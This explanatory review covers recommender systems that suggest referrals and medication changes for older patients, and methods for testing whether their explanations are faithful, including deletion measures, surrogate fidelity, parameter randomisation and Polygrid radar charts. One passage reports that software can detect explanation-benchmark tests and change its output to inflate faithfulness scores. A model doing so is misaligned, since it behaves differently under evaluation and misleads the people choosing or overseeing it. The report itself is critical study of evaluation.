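# Faithful explanations from recommender systems to clinicians caring for older patients

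## What do recommender systems do in the care of older patients?

A recommender system is software that scores or ranks options for a particular person. In the care of older people, the options are referrals, medicines or other interventions for one patient, and the system may send its suggestion to a clinician, who decides whether to act on it. Some systems also give a reason for the suggestion. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed to reach its output. A plausible explanation convinces a professional but may not be faithful.

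*An Interpretable Recommendation Model for Psychometric Data* (de Lima, Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that suggests referrals after a primary care professional has assessed an older patient. The professional enters the patient's five scores, one each for the senses, cognition, vitality, movement and psychological state. From these the program computes a number for each of three referrals and compares it with that referral's threshold. The results for this patient are 0.647 against 0.572, 0.565 against 0.505, and 0.356 against 0.488, so the program suggests the first two referrals. The professional is free to take up both, one or neither. The patient's scores derive from a Brazilian national survey of ageing, but the survey recorded no referrals, so the researchers generated artificial ones for the program to predict.

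### From assessment to care plan

Scores like these are part of comprehensive geriatric assessment, in which a care team systematically assesses an older person's physical, mental, functional and social condition and uses the results to plan care. Leinert, Brefka and colleagues (2025) write in *Standard-of-care vs expert-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* that the assessment aims to identify the treatment and care a person needs and to start it, so that fewer patients lose function and more of them still live at home months after a hospital stay. For primary care, *The Italian guideline on comprehensive geriatric assessment (CGA) for the older persons* weakly suggests the assessment as a way to reduce hospital admissions, and advises against using it solely to lower mortality or admissions to institutions.

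An assessment usually leads to a recommendation. In an emergency-department trial, *Systematic geriatric assessment for older patients with frailty in the emergency department*, the study physicians made recommendations for 202 of the 213 patients they assessed. They gave advice about medication for 168 patients and about home care or rehabilitation at home for 65.

Professionals use standardised instruments, which are questionnaires or tests with fixed items and a fixed scoring procedure, so that they can compare assessments. An item might ask how well the person can concentrate, with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The answers to related items combine into a domain score, the patient's score on one part of the instrument. The WHOQOL-BREF, a World Health Organization (WHO) quality-of-life questionnaire, has four domains (physical health, psychological health, social relationships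 and environment), each scored from 4 to 20. One participant in a Brazilian dataset scored 13.1, 11.3, 12.0 and 10.5, a total of 46.9. Another scored 14.9, 15.3, 17.3 and 16.0, a total of 63.5. Under a published rule with a cutoff of 60, the first person has poor quality of life and the second has good. However, a care plan depends on which domains are low, and the total doesn't show that.

The theory behind such instruments comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly. For one patient, the score on domain k is

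xₖ = λₖη + εₖ

where η is the patient's true position on the hidden attribute (quality of life, say), λₖ is how strongly that attribute drives domain k, and εₖ is measurement error. The error term matters to any program that works from the scores. Two patients in the same condition can score slightly differently and land on opposite sides of a referral's threshold.

Much current work uses what the WHO calls intrinsic capacity, the physical and mental capacities a person can draw on in everyday life. Instruments usually divide it into the five domains from the opening case. The WHO's programme for primary care, Integrated Care for Older People (ICOPE), starts with a short screening test, followed by an in-depth assessment and a personalised care plan, as Boishus, Berbon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effect of the WHO ICOPE prevention program on falls and mobility functions*. The in-depth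 assessment uses familiar clinical tests. In a pilot in Andorra, participants took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, drew a clock face and answered the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (*Implementation and validation of the WHO ICOPE framework in andorra*).

The care plan is a list of interventions and referrals that the professional, patient and family agree on. The list is sometimes ordered by priority. For example, the standard inventory of the Brazilian Society of Geriatrics and Gerontology has a section where the professional records the plan with the interventions most able to reduce functional decline at the top.

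### The care plan as a prediction task

A program can learn to draft such a list from past assessments and the plans that followed them. De Lima and colleagues cite a study in which Tavassoli and colleagues assessed the intrinsic capacity of more than ten thousand people aged 60 and over. Primary-care teams met those with health problems and made 22 kinds of recommendations or referrals, which de Lima and colleagues estimate came to about 4.5 per person.

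Each row of a table X holds one patient's domain scores. The matching row of a second table Y has a 1 for every intervention the team chose and a 0 for every one it did not. The program has to find a function that turns a row of X into the right row of Y. Computer scientists call this multilabel classification, because one patient can receive several labels at once. With 22 interventions there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible plans, far too many to learn one by one. A common solution is to split the problem into 22 separate yes-or-no questions, answer each from the same scores and combine the answers.

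When priority matters, the task becomes label ranking, in which the system outputs an ordered list of interventions and may leave out those that do not apply. One simple method scores every intervention for the patient, sorts them by score and drops the irrelevant ones.

A program's measured performance depends on how its mistakes are counted. Subset accuracy is the share of patients for whom the predicted plan matches the professional's plan exactly. Hamming loss is the share of individual yes-or-no decisions that differ. A plan that is right on 21 of 22 options counts as a failure under subset accuracy, but its Hamming loss is less than 5%. Hamming loss can also make a poor program look good. In a set of 128 patients from São Paulo with real referrals, patients averaged about 1.08 of the 11 possible referrals, so a program that never recommended anything would agree with the professionals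 on roughly 90% of the decisions.

Both measures reward agreement with what professionals did, regardless of whether the patient got better. If the teams in the data overlooked hearing loss, a program that copies them accurately will overlook it too. This is a problem because referral rates differ considerably between primary-care professionals, for largely unexplained reasons. De Lima and colleagues hope that a model trained on experienced practitioners' decisions could help students and novices, and eventually reduce the unwarranted variation in referrals.

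Recommender systems can also be trained to predict patients' outcomes instead of professionals' recommendations. In *Using machine learning algorithms to guide rehabilitation planning for home care clients*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2007) used standardised assessments of 24,724 home-care clients in Ontario to identify those with potential for rehabilitation. They counted clients as having that potential if their daily functioning later improved or the home-care programme discharged them home.

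### How this differs from recommending films

The best-known recommendation technique is collaborative filtering, which compares the behaviour of many users. *Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopping site showing what other customers also bought. The technique was developed on data with thousands of users and items, where each user has rated only a small fraction of the items, so much of the work is predicting the missing ratings.

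Geriatric data have almost the opposite structure. Every patient has a score on every domain because the professional went through the whole instrument. De Lima and colleagues compare this to a film dataset in which all viewers rated the same films on a questionnaire as they left the cinema. There are 11 or 22 options instead of thousands. There are often few patients as well, and real referrals are hard to obtain. De Lima and colleagues could not get access to the large WHO-style datasets they wanted.

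The biggest difference between recommending care and recommending films is the stakes. A poor film suggestion wastes an evening and reduces trust in the service. A needless referral takes up a frail person's time and a specialist's appointment, and a wrong change of medicine can do direct harm. Designers therefore often have a professional decide whether to follow each recommendation. She needs an explanation as well as the recommendation to judge whether it suits the patient.

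### What the systems recommend

Besides care-plan referrals, the most heavily tested recommendations are about medicines, especially deprescribing, which is the planned stopping or reduction of drugs that may do an older person more harm than good. MedSafer, a Canadian program, checks a patient's medicines and diagnoses against published criteria for risky prescribing. It then sorts the drugs that might be stopped by level of risk. The prescriber decides what to do with its report.

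*Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* (McDonald, Estey and colleagues, 2025) tested MedSafer, a decision support tool for deprescribing, with 725 residents of five care homes in New Brunswick, where routine standardised assessments already held the necessary data. The homes began with their ordinary medication reviews and switched, in random order, to reviews with a MedSafer report. Prescribers stopped or reduced at least one potentially inappropriate medicine for 12.7% of residents in the ordinary phase and for 36.4% with the reports. These raw figures overstate the effect, because they imply an odds ratio of nearly 4, which fell to 1.58 after adjustment for time period, site and residents' characteristics. The adjusted odds of falls were also 1.77 times as high with the reports. McDonald and colleagues could not say whether the medicine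 changes or the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic caused this.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Polypharmacy in Older Adults*, a 2026 narrative review, describes a trial of MedSafer with 5,698 patients in 11 Canadian hospitals. More patients stopped taking a risky medicine with MedSafer, but adverse drug events over the next 30 days did not fall significantly. *Deprescribing in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* covers a Brazilian general-practice trial in which a prescribing tool on a tablet made no difference. After three months, 31% of patients whose doctors had the tool still had an inappropriate prescription, compared with 32% of the other patients. Trials like these compare care with and without the software, so they cannot show what an explanation adds.

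Other systems suggest where a patient should go after hospital. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* (Kocar, Rieger and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from Ulm, Germany, matched geriatricians' advice for 82% of 169 surgical patients, compared with 73% for usual care. In nursing homes, software can rank residents' calls by urgency for the staff on duty.

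### How many systems give an explanation

Few published recommender systems for older people would suit the professional in the opening case. De Lima and colleagues searched three databases, added studies from an earlier search of their own, and found 40 recommender systems for older people's health. Thirteen used at least one standardised instrument. Six gave explanations, and they judged the explanations faithful in four of these. Only two systems combined a standardised instrument with a faithful explanation.

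| Systems for older people | Number of 40 |
|---|---|
| Standardised instrument and faithful explanation | 2 |
| Standardised instrument, no explanation | 11 |
| No standardised instrument, faithful explanation | 2 |
| No standardised instrument, explanation from a separate method | 2 |
| Neither instrument nor explanation | 23 |

Most of the 40 systems give advice directly to the older person, on exercise, diet or local services. Based on the review's descriptions, only ten are for professionals. Four of those ten explain their recommendations, and two of the four do so faithfully.

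These two systems are also the two that use standardised instruments, and neither is a strong precedent. One is an earlier system by de Lima's group, which tested it on real quality-of-life assessments paired with artificial interventions. The other, from Spain, uses clinical guidelines to advise primary-care professionals on medicines for patients who take many of them. De Lima and colleagues could not determine how it uses the patients' assessment scores.

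The label "faithful" should also be treated with some caution, because de Lima and colleagues assigned it themselves from published descriptions of the systems. One system they counted recommends physical activity to nursing-home residents and gives reasons such as "your doctor advised it to lower your cholesterol". Another tells older people how much money they would save on energy by changing a routine. Either explanation might report what the program computed, or might equally be a sensible thing to say about the advice, and a reader of the article can't easily tell which.

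El Miayar and Berrado (2026) found the same scarcity in *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice*, a larger review of 136 journal articles from 2014 to 2025 on health recommenders for patients of all ages. They found no report of any explanation in 59.6% of the articles. Five systems were in routine use and 120 were research prototypes. Three had a user study as their main evaluation, while 99 relied on offline tests, in which researchers run the program on stored data without users.

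A system may have a feature that its paper doesn't report, as El Miayar and Berrado acknowledge. One reviewer screened the articles. A second independently coded 30 of them, but only for how close each system was to clinical use, so nobody independently checked the figure for explanations. Both reviews also searched for variants of the word "recommender", which tends to miss programs whose makers call them decision support, such as MedSafer. Some of the systems with the best trial evidence in older patients are therefore probably missing from both counts.

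## What makes an explanation faithful, and how can that be tested?

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the calculation behind it, and anyone can check this if the program is small enough. For example, an invented program suggests a falls clinic for older patients who score at least 0.55. It adds 0.5 to a patient's score if she walks slowly, 0.3 if she takes five or more medicines and 0.1 if she has fallen before.

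A patient with all three risk factors scores 0.9. Suppose the program explains her referral with "because she fell before". Most clinicians would find this plausible, since people who have fallen once are more likely to fall again. But without the fall she would score 0.8 and still be referred, whereas without the slow gait she would score 0.4 and the program would withdraw the referral. The fall did add 0.1 to her score, so the explanation is partly true, but it misleads the clinician about what the decision depended on. If a colleague had timed the patient's walk incorrectly, the clinician would see no reason to check it.

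### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation can be faithful to the model, plausible to the reader, understandable, and medically correct. Each property can hold without the other three, though examples of this are a little contrived.

Suppose another program has learned to add points when an assessment took place on a Monday, and it prints its calculation as "0.6 × v17 + 0.2 × v22". This printout is faithful, even though a clinician can't tell that v17 means Monday, nothing in the line is persuasive, and Mondays don't cause falls. The explanation "Because her surname begins with M" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful because the program never had access to the patient's surname. It is also medically absurd, and no clinician would believe it.

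A program could attach the phrase "failing vestibular compensation" to all its referrals. The expert tone may convince a busy reader who doesn't know what the phrase means, even if the patient's balance organs are healthy and the program has no data on them. That explanation is only plausible. An explanation can also be medically correct without being faithful. Timolol eye drops, a treatment for glaucoma, can slow the heart enough to make someone faint, which is a real reason to worry about falls, but a program with no record of eye drops can't have based its referral on them. If the explanation reads only "topical β-antagonist, ?bradyarrhythmia", the reader may neither understand it nor take it seriously.

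Recent papers usually trace the difference between faithfulness and plausibility to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software. Jacovi and Goldberg credited earlier writers with both ideas, but complained that researchers kept confusing the two, often without saying which they had measured. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes that the model relied on that reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge no hint that anything is wrong.

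Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. So geriatricians' ratings of a program's explanations measure plausibility, as do comparisons between the program's reasons and reasons that people have written down. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021), a study of shopping recommendations, uses a "user-oriented" score to compare the program's reasons with what customers praised in their reviews, and a separate "model-oriented" score to evaluate those reasons against the model.

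An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text as its explanation. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the program reached its answers.

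### The calculation as the standard

De Lima and colleagues formally define an explanation as faithful to the degree that the computation graph behind the prediction can be recovered from it. A computation graph is a diagram of the calculation that leads from the inputs to the output, in which each node holds a value and each line between nodes has a weight. The definition does not depend on the reader's opinion of the explanation.

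The falls-clinic program's graph has three inputs, three weights and one output, which the program compares with its threshold. An explanation that lists all of these is completely faithful, because a reader could redraw the graph from it. The explanation "because she walks slowly" names only one input and gives no weights.

The strength of this definition is that two people who disagree about an explanation can compare it with the model, without having to decide whether it seems right.

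But a short explanation has to leave something out. De Lima and colleagues count 6 weights in a linear model with five inputs and 36 in a small neural network with five units in its middle layer. Many models have thousands. The definition allows for degrees of faithfulness but provides no scale. "Because she walks slowly" could be scored as recovering one of three weights or 0.5 of the 0.9 points, but neither score follows from the definition.

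Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations are approximations, which lose information by definition, so they will differ from the model on some inputs. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Their argument barely applies to the falls-clinic program, whose whole calculation can be stated in one sentence, but it applies to most larger models.

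Different calculations can also produce the same answers. A programmer could replace the falls-clinic sum with a table of eight rows, one for each combination of the three risk factors, and enter the score for each by hand. Every patient would get the same score. Under de Lima and colleagues' definition, the two programs need different explanations because their graphs differ. But many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without defending. On that assumption, a method that explained the two programs differently would be unfaithful. Most tests in use rely only on inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two programs.

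### Deleting inputs

The most common test is to delete an input and see how the output changes. If s(x) is the model's score for patient x, the effect of input i is

effect of i = s(x) − s(x without i)

In the falls-clinic program, the effects are 0.5 for slow gait, 0.3 for the medicines and 0.1 for the previous fall. An explanation that ranks these inputs in a different order fails the test.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations of text-reading models, turned this idea into two widely used measures. Both apply to explanations that pick out a set of inputs R as the reason for an output:

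comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model depended on the inputs in R. Sufficiency works the other way round. A low value means that the inputs in R nearly reproduce the score by themselves. For the patient with all three risk factors, the results are:

| Reason given | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
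|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous fall | 0.8, refer | 0.1 | 0.1, don't refer | 0.8 |
| Slow gait | 0.4, don't refer | 0.5 | 0.5, don't refer | 0.4 |
| Slow gait and five or more medicines | 0.1, don't refer | 0.8 | 0.8, refer | 0.1 |

Slow gait is necessary for this patient's referral but not sufficient, because alone it falls just short of 0.55. The longest explanation also has the best results, and listing every input would do better still, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, averaged the results, and compared that average with the one from a random ranking of the words.

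One of their datasets shows how plausible an explanation can be without being very faithful. The model's task was to determine from articles about clinical trials whether a treatment had raised or lowered some outcome. DeYoung and colleagues treated the model's attention weights, which a neural network uses to combine information from different words, as a possible explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weights' agreement with passages marked by human annotators was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But deleting the words with the most attention had almost no effect on the model's confidence, just like deleting random words. The model wasn't very good at this task, and no explanation method identified words whose deletion had a large effect. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, deleting the words with the most attention lowered confidence by 0.080, and deleting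 random words lowered it by 0.072. Deleting words chosen by LIME, a post hoc method, lowered it by 0.223, although those words agreed less well with the human annotations.

A serious problem with deletion is that it creates impossible patients, because something has to stand in for the missing input. No domain score on the WHOQOL-BREF can be below 4, so replacing one with zero describes a person who can't exist. Replacing it with the average isn't always better, since a bedbound patient could end up with average mobility and the lowest possible vitality. The model has never learned from such patients, so its score may drop suddenly because the input is strange, not because the removed information was important.

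Explanations of film recommendations face a similar problem when they compare a real user with an imaginary one who has watched nothing. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) uses the histories of real users for the comparison instead. A geriatric version could take the replacement scores from a real patient, though someone would still have to choose which patient.

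Deleting one input at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose a program adds 0.6 to a patient's score if she has slow gait or poor balance, and she has both. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, although together they account for the whole referral. Researchers can catch this by deleting inputs in groups. Shapley values, a popular kind of feature attribution, average over many such groups.

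Finally, a model can score well on these measures for reasons unrelated to its explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way to raise the scores without changing the model's accuracy. Because a text with missing words looks different from a complete one, software can detect the test and alter its output. On the clinical-trial articles, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65 even when the "explanation" was a random ranking of the words. A hospital that chose software based on such a score would therefore learn very little about its explanations.

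### Imitating the model

Some explanations are themselves small models. A developer may train a short list of rules to copy a black-box model and then show clinicians the rules. The usual test of such a copy, or surrogate, is its fidelity:

fidelity = patients for whom the copy and the model agree ÷ all patients

The rule "refer everyone who walks slowly" can serve as a copy of the falls-clinic program. It gives the same answer as the program for seven of the eight possible combinations of the three risk factors. The exception is the patient whose only risk factor is slow walking, whom the program scores at 0.5 and doesn't refer.

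If the eight combinations are equally common, fidelity is 87.5%. In a clinic where 40 of every 100 patients have slow gait and nothing else, it is 60%. Fidelity depends on the patients as well as the copy, so a developer's result may not hold in another clinic. When referrals are rare, a copy that never recommends one can also have high fidelity, just as it can score well on Hamming loss.

A clinician can predict every referral from an explanation with perfect fidelity and still not know how much each risk factor counts. The rule "Refer anyone who walks slowly and has at least one of the other risk factors" matches the program for all eight combinations, but it would match equally well if five or more medicines added 0.1 to the score instead of 0.3.

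### Randomising the model's parameters

The parameters of a model are the numbers it has learned from data, such as the three weights in the falls-clinic program. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when those numbers change. They studied saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. Their test has three steps. The researcher generates an explanation, replaces the learned parameters with random ones, and generates the explanation again for the same input. A rank correlation can then measure the similarity:

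similarity = correlation(ranking before, ranking after)

A correlation near 1 is a bad sign, because the explanation has barely changed even though the model has lost everything it learned. If the falls-clinic weights became 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, a method that ranks factors by their weights would reverse its ranking, giving a correlation of −1. A method that always puts the previous fall first, because clinicians expect to see it there, would produce the same ranking as before, giving a correlation of 1.

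According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods depended on neither the model's parameters nor its training data. One was guided backpropagation, which produces attractive, sharp-edged maps.

Later work makes this failure less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. A method may therefore fail because the task is poorly suited to revealing differences between the trained model and the random one.

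Passing doesn't prove much either, so the test is best for ruling methods out. A method that uses the weights but lists the inputs from least to most important would pass, because its explanations would change whenever the weights changed, even though they would be exactly backwards.

### Asking people to predict the output

In forward simulation, a participant sees the input and the explanation, but not the model's output, and predicts the output. The result is the share of correct predictions for referrals, or the average distance between the prediction and the model's output when that output is a number. Participants don't rate the explanation, so the test avoids the most obvious problem with asking for opinions.

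Researchers disagree about what forward simulation measures. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to check fidelity when the explanation can't make predictions by itself. De Lima and colleagues use success at forward simulation to measure interpretability, and apply the term "faithfulness" only to the computation graph. Their usage is clearer, because a person can have a completely faithful explanation and still fail to predict the model's output if the arithmetic is too hard.

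The largest experiments used lay participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on apartment prices. In the first, each participant saw a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, with its weights shown or hidden, and guessed its predictions for twelve apartments. All participants saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions were identical, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, despite having the most information.

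Being able to predict the model's output didn't make people better at using it. People shown the clear two-feature model followed its good predictions no more closely than the others did. People who saw a model's weights were also less likely to correct its large errors on unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The main weakness of forward simulation with clinicians is that they can predict the model's output using a different method from the model's. De Lima and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a layperson predicts house prices from a diagram of a linear model. She can use what she knows about houses to check her answer when the inputs have names such as "house age", but not when the researcher replaces those names with meaningless symbols. Her results would probably differ even though the model is identical in both cases.

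A good study would include patients for whom the program and ordinary clinical judgement differ. If a patient has a slow gait, eight medicines and a recent fall, a geriatrician will guess that the program suggests a falls clinic, whatever the explanation, so a correct guess is almost no evidence about the explanation. Another patient has also fallen and takes eight medicines, but walks at a normal speed. Many clinicians would expect a referral, but the program gives 0.4 and doesn't suggest one. Someone who predicts this correctly has probably learned it from the explanation. The study should also have a comparison group that sees no explanation, and the explanations must not give away the answer, as "she needs the clinic because..." would.

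### Explaining why one option outranked another

A clinician who sees a ranked list may ask why the falls clinic came above a medication review. Suppose a second part of the invented program scores medication reviews, adding 0.1 for slow gait, 0.6 for five or more medicines and 0.1 for a previous fall. The same patient scores 0.8 for the review and 0.9 for the clinic, so the clinic comes first.

| Risk factor | Points for falls clinic | Points for medication review | Difference |
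|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gait | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Five or more medicines | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Previous fall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The medicines add 0.3 to the clinic's score, so a faithful explanation of why the program suggested the clinic at all would include them. But they count against the clinic when it is compared with the review. The previous fall makes no difference to the order. Only slow gait explains why the clinic ranks above the review. Without it, the review would score higher, by 0.7 to 0.4.

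Most fidelity measures for recommenders don't address this question, because they follow one recommended item. Barkan and colleagues use several, all of which involve removing or keeping the few most important items in a user's history. If y is the recommended item:

DEL = score of y without those items ÷ original score of y

INS = score of y with only those items ÷ original score of y

CDCG = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank of y without those items)

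A faithful explanation should have low DEL and CDCG and high INS. For "slow gait" and the falls clinic, DEL is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, and INS is 0.56. CDCG is 1 if the recommended item stays in first place and 0.5 if it falls to third. POS measures whether the item is still among the top few. Earlier versions of these tests removed a fixed percentage of each user's history and didn't separate items that supported a recommendation from items that counted against it. Newer versions remove only two to four items, about as many as a person would read.

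Barkan and colleagues' method generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. It did better than every rival they tested, but the comparison favored it because it selects explanations by a fidelity measure and was judged by measures of the same kind.

Other researchers also consider the competing items. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes removing what the explanation cites from the user's history, then subtracting the recommended item's new score from that of the strongest competing item. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026) includes a measure of how much the whole list changes, with more weight on the top positions.

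Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, test the comparison directly. They look for the fewest items they can remove from a user's history to move the lower-ranked recommendation above the higher one. In one example, removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* moved *Braveheart* above *Alien*. They also report coverage, the share of users for whom they could reverse the pair. With the better of two film recommenders, their best method reversed 92% of the pairs but had to remove 21 films on average, too many for a useful explanation. They tested the method on data about films, music and Pinterest, but not yet with users.

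The average number of films removed can mislead because it omits every pair that a method failed to reverse, so a method that reverses only the easy pairs may look concise. The search also follows the method's own ranking of the films, so it can miss a smaller set. With five domain scores, a computer can avoid this second problem by trying all 31 possible sets. But removing a score is less realistic than removing a film, because many viewers haven't seen *Halloween*, while a patient with no cognition score is unusual.

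There is sometimes a good reason why the order of two recommendations can't be reversed. Varasteh and colleagues suggest that there may be no realistic change to a user's history that would rank an obscure art film above a blockbuster. Similarly, a program trained on care plans that nearly all include exercise advice might rank that advice first for every patient. The faithful explanation would be that the advice is common in those plans, and any explanation based on the patient's own scores would be misleading.

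### Whether the tests agree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the tests can contradict one another even when carried out perfectly. They built a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Deleting the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, each giving every input a number for its importance.

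One of their measures, infidelity, compares these numbers with the actual effects of deletion. In this example, it is the average of (stated importance − actual effect)² over the four inputs. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used the two inputs ranked highest in each explanation.

| Stated importance of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
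|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of deleting each input on its own, but it does worst on the other two measures because the inputs in this model work in combination. Its two top inputs give a score of only 1 by themselves.

Shanklin and colleagues built this example to produce a contradiction, so it can't show how common contradictions are. Other work suggests they are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method that came first on one measure often came last on another. It advises researchers to use several measures and report where they disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of language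 models' written explanations were compared on one set of common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would disagree.

None of these comparisons used data from geriatric care. The disagreement might be smaller for patients' scores, which are fewer and more meaningful than the words of a text, but that is a guess. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, calls it "an open validation problem".

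Shanklin and colleagues argue that the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation should claim, so they don't expect a better measure to end the disagreement. "Because she walks slowly" could mean that the patient's referral depends on her slow gait, which is true, since the score is 0.4 without it. It could also mean that slow gait is enough for a referral, which is false, since slow gait alone gives a score of 0.5. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning, and sufficiency tests the second.

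The right test depends on what the clinician wants to do with the explanation. If she suspects that someone timed the walk incorrectly, she needs to know whether the referral depends on the recorded time. If she wants to know whether the program will refer her next patient, who also walks slowly but has no other risk factor, she needs to know whether slow gait alone is enough for a referral.

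## Can the explanation be the calculation itself?

If a model's whole calculation is small enough to show to a clinician, the developer doesn't need a separate explanation, and nothing is lost through approximation. De Lima and colleagues took this approach with Polygrid, the program that suggested two referrals in the opening case.

Polygrid's explanations are radar charts. Each has one axis per domain, all starting from the centre of a circle. Marking the patient's score on each axis and joining the marks produces a polygon. The format is familiar in geriatrics. De Lima and colleagues found five research groups that had independently proposed it for displaying assessment results.

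### From scores to referrals

Polygrid first divides each score by the highest score in the data for the same domain. For example, patient 89 in the quality-of-life data, whose total is 46.9, has a social score of 12.0. The highest social score is 20, so the scaled score is 0.600. The patient's other scaled scores are 0.767 for physical health, 0.630 for psychological health and 0.525 for environment. Scaling can change which domain looks worse. Patient 89's psychological score, 11.3, is lower than the social score, but it is higher after scaling because the highest psychological score in the data is 18.

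The program then draws the scaled scores as a polygon. The axes are equally spaced, so the angle between neighbours is 90° with four domains and 72° with five. Each pair of neighbouring scores forms a triangle with the centre, and the area of the polygon is the sum of these triangles. For d domains,

area = ½ sin(2π/d) × (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_d x₁)

With four domains the sine is 1. For patient 89, the area is

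½ × (0.767 × 0.630 + 0.630 × 0.600 + 0.600 × 0.525 + 0.525 × 0.767) = 0.79

Patient 30, whose quality-of-life total was 63.5, has scaled scores of 0.867, 0.852, 0.867 and 0.800 and an area of 1.43.

For each intervention, Polygrid averages the scores of all patients who received it and draws the result as an outline. It also divides the disc into cells, like a dartboard. The simplest versions have one sector per domain, and larger ones have several sectors per domain and several rings. The program measures how much of each patient's polygon lies in each cell.

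Next it learns a weight for every cell and every intervention. It chooses the weights by least squares, so that the weighted areas add up to nearly 1 for patients who received the intervention and nearly 0 for the others. For a new patient, the score of intervention j is

score of j = wⱼ₁s₁ + wⱼ₂s₂ + … + wⱼₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the areas of the patient's polygon in the n cells and the w's are the weights for that intervention. Polygrid recommends the intervention if the score reaches a threshold, which it also learns from the data. In the opening case there were five cells and three referrals, so the program had 15 weights and three thresholds. The numbers it compared with those thresholds were weighted areas of this kind.

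The clinician sees all this as a grid, with the patient's polygon on the left. The top row has a disc for each referral, with colours for the weights, the average outline and the threshold. Below each disc is a copy of the patient's polygon, filled with that referral's colours and labelled with the weighted area. The label is green if the program recommends the referral.

The colours take some practice to read because weights can be negative. In these data, high scores mean good capacity, so a program that refers people with poor mobility would probably need negative weights near the mobility axis. The referral's score would then rise as the polygon shrank near that axis.

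### Why the diagram counts as faithful

The diagram meets de Lima and colleagues' definition of faithfulness because a reader can recover the computation graph from it. It shows the scores, cells, weights and thresholds, and the user can inspect their values. The average outline helps to arrange the charts, but the program doesn't use it to calculate a patient's score, so a clinician who only compares the patient's shape with the outline is using a different method from Polygrid's.

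One version classifies people's quality of life as good or poor. It adds a constant to each weighted area and picks the class with the higher score.

| | Patient 89 | Patient 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of polygon | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| Weighted area for "good" | 1.097 | 2.033 |
| Constant for "good" | −1.303 | −1.303 |
| Score for "good" | −0.206 | 0.730 |
| Score for "poor" | 1.206 | 0.270 |

For both people, the weighted area is about 1.4 times the plain area. The program therefore roughly multiplies the plain area by 1.4, subtracts 1.3, and answers "good" if the result is more than 0.5, which happens when the plain area is more than about 1.3. The labels in these data came from the published cutoff of 60 points, and someone exactly on the cutoff, with 15 points in each domain, also has a plain area of about 1.3. The reader can work out from the diagram roughly what rule the program has learned.

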